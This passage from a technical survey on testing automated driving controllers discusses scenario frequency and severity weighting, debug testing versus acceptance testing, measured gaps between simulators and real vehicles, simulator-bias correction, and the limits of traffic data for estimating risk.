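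The tester can also work out how wrong the frequencies would have to be to change the ranking. If gentle cut-ins stay at 8%, A remains ahead until abrupt ones exceed about 8.3% of scenarios, four times the estimate. A rough estimate is good enough here, but if the threshold had been 2.5%, the ranking would be little better than a guess.

Weighting violations by severity could reverse the order again. If a violation during steady following means the gap is briefly too short, and one during an abrupt cut-in is usually a crash, they shouldn't count equally. B becomes the better controller once a violation in an abrupt cut-in counts more than about 4.4 times as much as one in the other two scenarios. At ten times as much, A's weighted total is 5.2 and B's is 3.9.

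*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) estimates scenario frequencies from crash records and recorded everyday driving. It found that the rate for a single scenario can differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between fatal and non-fatal crashes. Popov and colleagues class accidents above 15 m/s (54 km/h) as serious, because severe injuries become likely in collisions between cars above that speed.

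A single weighting of scrapes against deaths is hard to defend. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) avoids this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. For each functional scenario and severity level, the tester multiplies how often the car meets the scenario by the probability of an event at least that severe, averaged over the concrete scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in real driving. The result must stay below the limit. Each limit applies to one functional scenario at a time, so whoever sets it has to know how many scenarios there are, because a hundred that each just meet the limit add up to a hundred times the limit.

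### Testing to find defects and testing to accept a car

Zhao and colleagues argue that neither a suite of hard scenarios nor the same number of ordinary ones always produces the safer car, though developers often assume the hard suite does. They start from software engineers' distinction between debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, and acceptance testing, which judges whether a product is good enough to release. Scenario suites suit debug testing because they concentrate on situations where failures seem likely, while test miles suit acceptance testing because they sample situations in their natural proportions.

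Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car safer. In a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60% of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Ten such faults together would cause about one failure in 500 years, while a single fault that causes a failure every five years causes failures a hundred times as often. Ordinary use is a good way to find that kind of fault.

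To compare the methods, Zhao and colleagues adapted a model from software testing. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction $q$ of the scenarios on the road. If any of $t$ tests exposes the fault, engineers fix it completely, and otherwise the car keeps it. With tests drawn in natural proportions, the expected failure rate afterwards is

$$q\,(1-q)^t$$

With a suite that runs $t_i$ tests in logical scenario $i$, each with a probability $d_i$ of exposing the fault, it is

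$$q \prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

In the paper's first case, the fault can appear in every logical scenario, as a failure to recognise an object might, and each test in the suite has the same probability $d$ of exposing it. Testing with the suite then leaves the car safer than testing in ordinary driving only if $d$ is greater than $q$. A suite of tight cut-ins in clear weather could easily be less likely than ordinary driving to expose a camera weakness at dusk.

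The second case puts the fault inside a single logical scenario, and the suite divides its tests equally among all of them. With invented numbers, the fault causes one failure in 1,000 scenarios, each method has 2,000 tests, and the suite has 20 logical scenarios. These are the probabilities that the fault survives:

| Share of driving taken up by the faulty logical scenario | Natural proportions | Equal division |
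|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.5% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 13.5% | 82% |

In the first row, natural sampling puts about 20 tests in the faulty scenario and the suite puts 100 there. In the second, natural sampling puts about 1,000 there and the suite still only 100, so most of the suite's effort goes to scenarios with nothing to find. (The paper's sentence on this second situation gives the suite the lower expected failure rate, but its own inequality implies a higher one.)

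The comparison assumes that every test takes the same effort. That is roughly true in a simulator, but on a real road a rare scenario might turn up only once in several days of driving. The comparison also assumes that a repair never creates a new fault, although retraining can.

Retraining and risk estimation also conflict when they use the same suite, because once the controller has been retrained on the suite's failures until none remain, its violation rate on that suite is useless as an estimate of the car's risk.

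### When the simulator differs from the road

Nearly all the rates in this chain come from simulators, so they describe a simulated road. Write $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ and $\mu_{\text{road}}$ for the true failure rates in the two places, with hats for the estimates from a limited number of runs. The difference between the estimates has three parts:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{sim}} - \hat\mu_{\text{road}} = (\hat\mu_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{sim}}) + (\mu_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{road}}) + (\mu_{\text{road}} - \hat\mu_{\text{road}})$$

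The outer two parts are sampling errors, which shrink with more runs. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which more runs don't reduce. If the true rate is 3% on the road and 1% in the simulator, a million simulated runs will give a narrow interval of about 0.98% to 1.02%, roughly a third of the road rate.

Zhao and colleagues propose a check for this. The tester chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, and the simulator passes if its estimate and the road estimate differ by less than the tolerance with at least that confidence. Their example uses made-up data, a tolerance of two percentage points and a required confidence of 95%. In it, 500 scenarios on real roads produce 17 near misses (3.4%), and 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios produce 45 (2.25%).

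The observed gap is 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88, so the probability that the difference lies within the tolerance is only about 83%, and the simulator fails. The tester doubles the simulated runs to 4,000 and gets 102 near misses, which raises the probability to 91%, but the simulator still fails. After someone improves the simulator, 2,000 new runs give 58 near misses (2.9%), and it narrowly passes.

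The extra runs in the second attempt helped less than they seem to. The 500 road scenarios account for 86% of the uncertainty, and even infinitely many simulated runs at the original near-miss rate of 2.25% would have raised the figure only from 83% to 85%. The rest of the gain came from the higher near-miss rate in the second batch. A tester in this position needs more road data or a better simulator.

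Passing the check doesn't make the estimate of the road rate more precise either. In the example, 50,000 runs in the approved simulator give a rate of 2.83%, with an interval of 2.69% to 2.98%, but that interval is for the simulator. Allowing for the two-point tolerance widens it to roughly 0.7% to 5%, which is wider than the range of about 1.8% to 5% from the 500 road scenarios alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore want to combine the check with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and development, but leave the method to future work.

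The check works worst for rare failures such as crashes, which matter most. If a car crashes in one of every 10,000 scenarios, there is a 95% chance that a sample of 500 road scenarios contains no crash. A simulator in which crashes are impossible would agree perfectly with that sample. The normal approximation behind the calculation also breaks down when failures are this rare. Failing the check is good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample unrepresentative, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate and the sample representative.

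Zhao and colleagues also point out that two estimates can agree even when the failures behind them are completely different. The check also treats a crash that happens only in the simulator, which wastes an engineer's time, the same as one that happens only on the road, which may kill someone.

### Measured gaps between simulators and real vehicles

A small-scale experiment produced this kind of false agreement. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and compared it with a simulated copy. They tested two driving systems, a network that steers from camera images and was trained on about 180,000 real ones, and a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them.

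They also tried two mixtures. In one, the real car drove on the track while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. These are the failures:

| System and track | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
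|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles in and after a curve | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

On an easier track, neither system failed in any of the five runs in each setting. In total, the real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated one in 5 of 29. These rates are similar, but every simulated failure came from a combination of system and track in which the real car never failed, so the simulator reproduced none of the real car's failures.

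The team traced the modular system's failures to perception. When they gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both on the real track and in the simulator. The simulated car also turned left in a circle 45% smaller than the real car's, but this mattered less. Replacing the simulated sensor data with real data corrected the verdicts, while replacing only the simulated car with a real one mostly didn't.

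There were few runs, and a toy-sized car at walking pace or slower is weak evidence of how large the gap is for a car on a motorway. Testing FADE's sensor faults on a full-size car could reveal only false alarms, not failures that the simulator had missed.

There is little direct evidence on whether simulated tests give the same pass/fail verdicts as real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 132 compare simulated and real results directly, but only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with safety outcomes. A study may show that its simulated images look more like photographs without showing that the car passes and fails the same tests in simulation as in reality.

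The network installed in a car can also differ from the one engineers developed. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who test self-driving systems at nine companies. One described networks that behave differently after engineers convert and shrink them to fit the car's computer. The interviewees also judged a simulator by whether it suits its purpose, which is the standard in the European rules. Seven of the nine were contacts of the researchers, so the group may not be typical of the industry.

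### Using real runs to correct simulated ones

Another approach is to accept that the simulator is biased and measure the bias in each scenario. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks and its own simulator, argues that comparing overall statistics, such as the distribution of speeds, can't reveal whether the simulator is wrong in particular situations. The company recommends comparing each simulated drive with an identical real one.

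Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, turned such pairs into an estimate of real performance. Write $F$ for a measurement on the road, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and $G$ for the same measurement in the simulator. With $n$ paired drives and $k$ further drives that exist only in simulation, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta\,G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta\,G'_j$$

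The second sum is the simulator's average, scaled by a factor $\beta$. The first corrects it by the average difference between road and simulator. If the simulator always overestimates by two metres, that error cancels out. $\beta$ depends on how strongly the road and simulator measurements are correlated. If they are unrelated, it is near zero and only the road data count.

The team tested this on an NVIDIA driving network, with a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives from their sensor logs. At junctions they had 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated closest distance was 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. A perfect simulator would have raised that number to at most 919, the total number of drives. The correlation is high partly because a rebuilt drive starts with the same cars in the same places. In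 a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulator added almost no precision.

The method estimates averages, and a controller that occasionally crashes can still have an acceptable average distance. The method also has little data to use when the event is rare. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a collision, every $F$ is zero and the estimated collision rate is zero, whatever the simulator shows. Luo and colleagues name worst-case performance as future work. They also assume that the drives are a random sample of the driving they want to assess, though companies tend to collect the interesting drives.

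### Can a suite rank controllers without an absolute rate?

A common reply is that developers rarely need an absolute rate. They want to know whether this week's version is better than last week's, and whether it fails anywhere the old one didn't. They can answer both questions with a fixed suite, without knowing how often each scenario occurs on the road.

This works when one version is at least as good in every logical scenario. If a new version of controller A breaks the rule in 0.8%, 4% and 15% of runs, compared with 1%, 4% and 20% before, it is better under any weights. It doesn't work when a version improves in some scenarios and gets worse in others, as with A and B. Catching regressions is easier still, because an engineer doesn't need to know how common a scenario is to replay one that the old version passed and the new one fails. Frequency matters again when the engineer has to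 decide whether to delay a release because of the failure. In the interviews by Song and colleagues, companies used logs from road driving to extend their scenario collections, which gives the regression tests some connection to what the cars meet on the road.

Ranking also assumes that the simulator misjudges both versions by about the same amount. That is plausible for two versions of one network with the same sensors, but it was false for the model car on the harder track. The modular system did better than the camera network in simulation (no failures in eight runs against five in five) and worse on the real car (four in eight against none in five). The simulated camera images caused problems for the camera network, while the flawless simulated depth data made the modular system look better than it was.

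In robotics the evidence is also mixed. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of nine navigation models on a small robot and in a scanned replica of the same laboratory. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.18, and nine of the 36 pairs of models changed order between the two settings. The paper's own benchmark compares rankings because its absolute measurements in simulation and on hardware weren't comparable. It covers only six combinations of planner and controller, so a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which studies robots that follow written instructions, also checks whether the same disturbances cause failures in simulation and in reality. That check would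 have exposed the false agreement in the model-car test.

Rankings hold up better between one simulated test and another. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that scores from a test built on recorded drives correlated strongly with closed-loop results across 83 planners, and that the test needed a sixth as many interactions with the simulated environment. Both tests could still make the same errors about driving on real roads.

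A regulator also can't use a ranking alone to tell whether either car is safe enough. If two controllers collide in 1% and 2% of scenarios, the first ranks higher but is still unfit for any road.

### Can traffic data supply the frequencies?

The other common reply is that researchers can find the frequencies by counting. Software labels recorded driving with events such as "lane change" and "braking", searches for the combination that defines a scenario, and counts how often it occurs per hour. *A Quantitative Method* takes this approach and notes that the data must be recorded under the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) also uses such frequencies to choose test scenarios, ranking each by how often it occurs combined with how hard it is to handle.

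Counting gives precise rates for common events but not for rare ones. Popov and colleagues divided human driving on multi-lane roads into eight states, according to whether the car was at a junction, driving fast, or braking, and measured how often cars moved between them. They saw cars on the open road go from fast driving to hard braking 2,870 times, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4% if the waiting times follow the distribution they assumed. They saw cars begin hard braking at speed inside a junction only twice, so their estimate of 1,800 per hour is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 220 to 5,000.

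More simulation doesn't reduce the uncertainty from limited traffic data, which Huang and colleagues measure by resampling. If the tester estimated the example's frequencies of 90%, 8% and 2% from 500 observed scenarios, A's risk is 1.62%, give or take about 0.24 points, even with unlimited simulation. A's lead over B is less uncertain, at 0.82 points give or take 0.16, because errors in the frequencies affect both controllers at once.

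Scenario frequencies also change over time, for example because of new roads or roadworks, and Zhao and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. If roadworks raised the share of abrupt cut-ins from 2% to 10%, and the share of steady following fell by the same 8 points, A's risk would rise to 3.1% and B's to 2.9%, so B would become the safer controller.

Finally, traffic data come mostly from human drivers, but a controller's driving affects the traffic around it. Other drivers are more likely to cut in front of a cautious car that leaves a long gap. If B drove that way and met twice as many cut-ins of both kinds as in the table, its risk would rise from 2.4% to 2.9%, even though it would handle each cut-in as before. Its tester would then have to count how often each scenario occurs in drives by B itself, or in simulated traffic that reacts to B as real drivers would.
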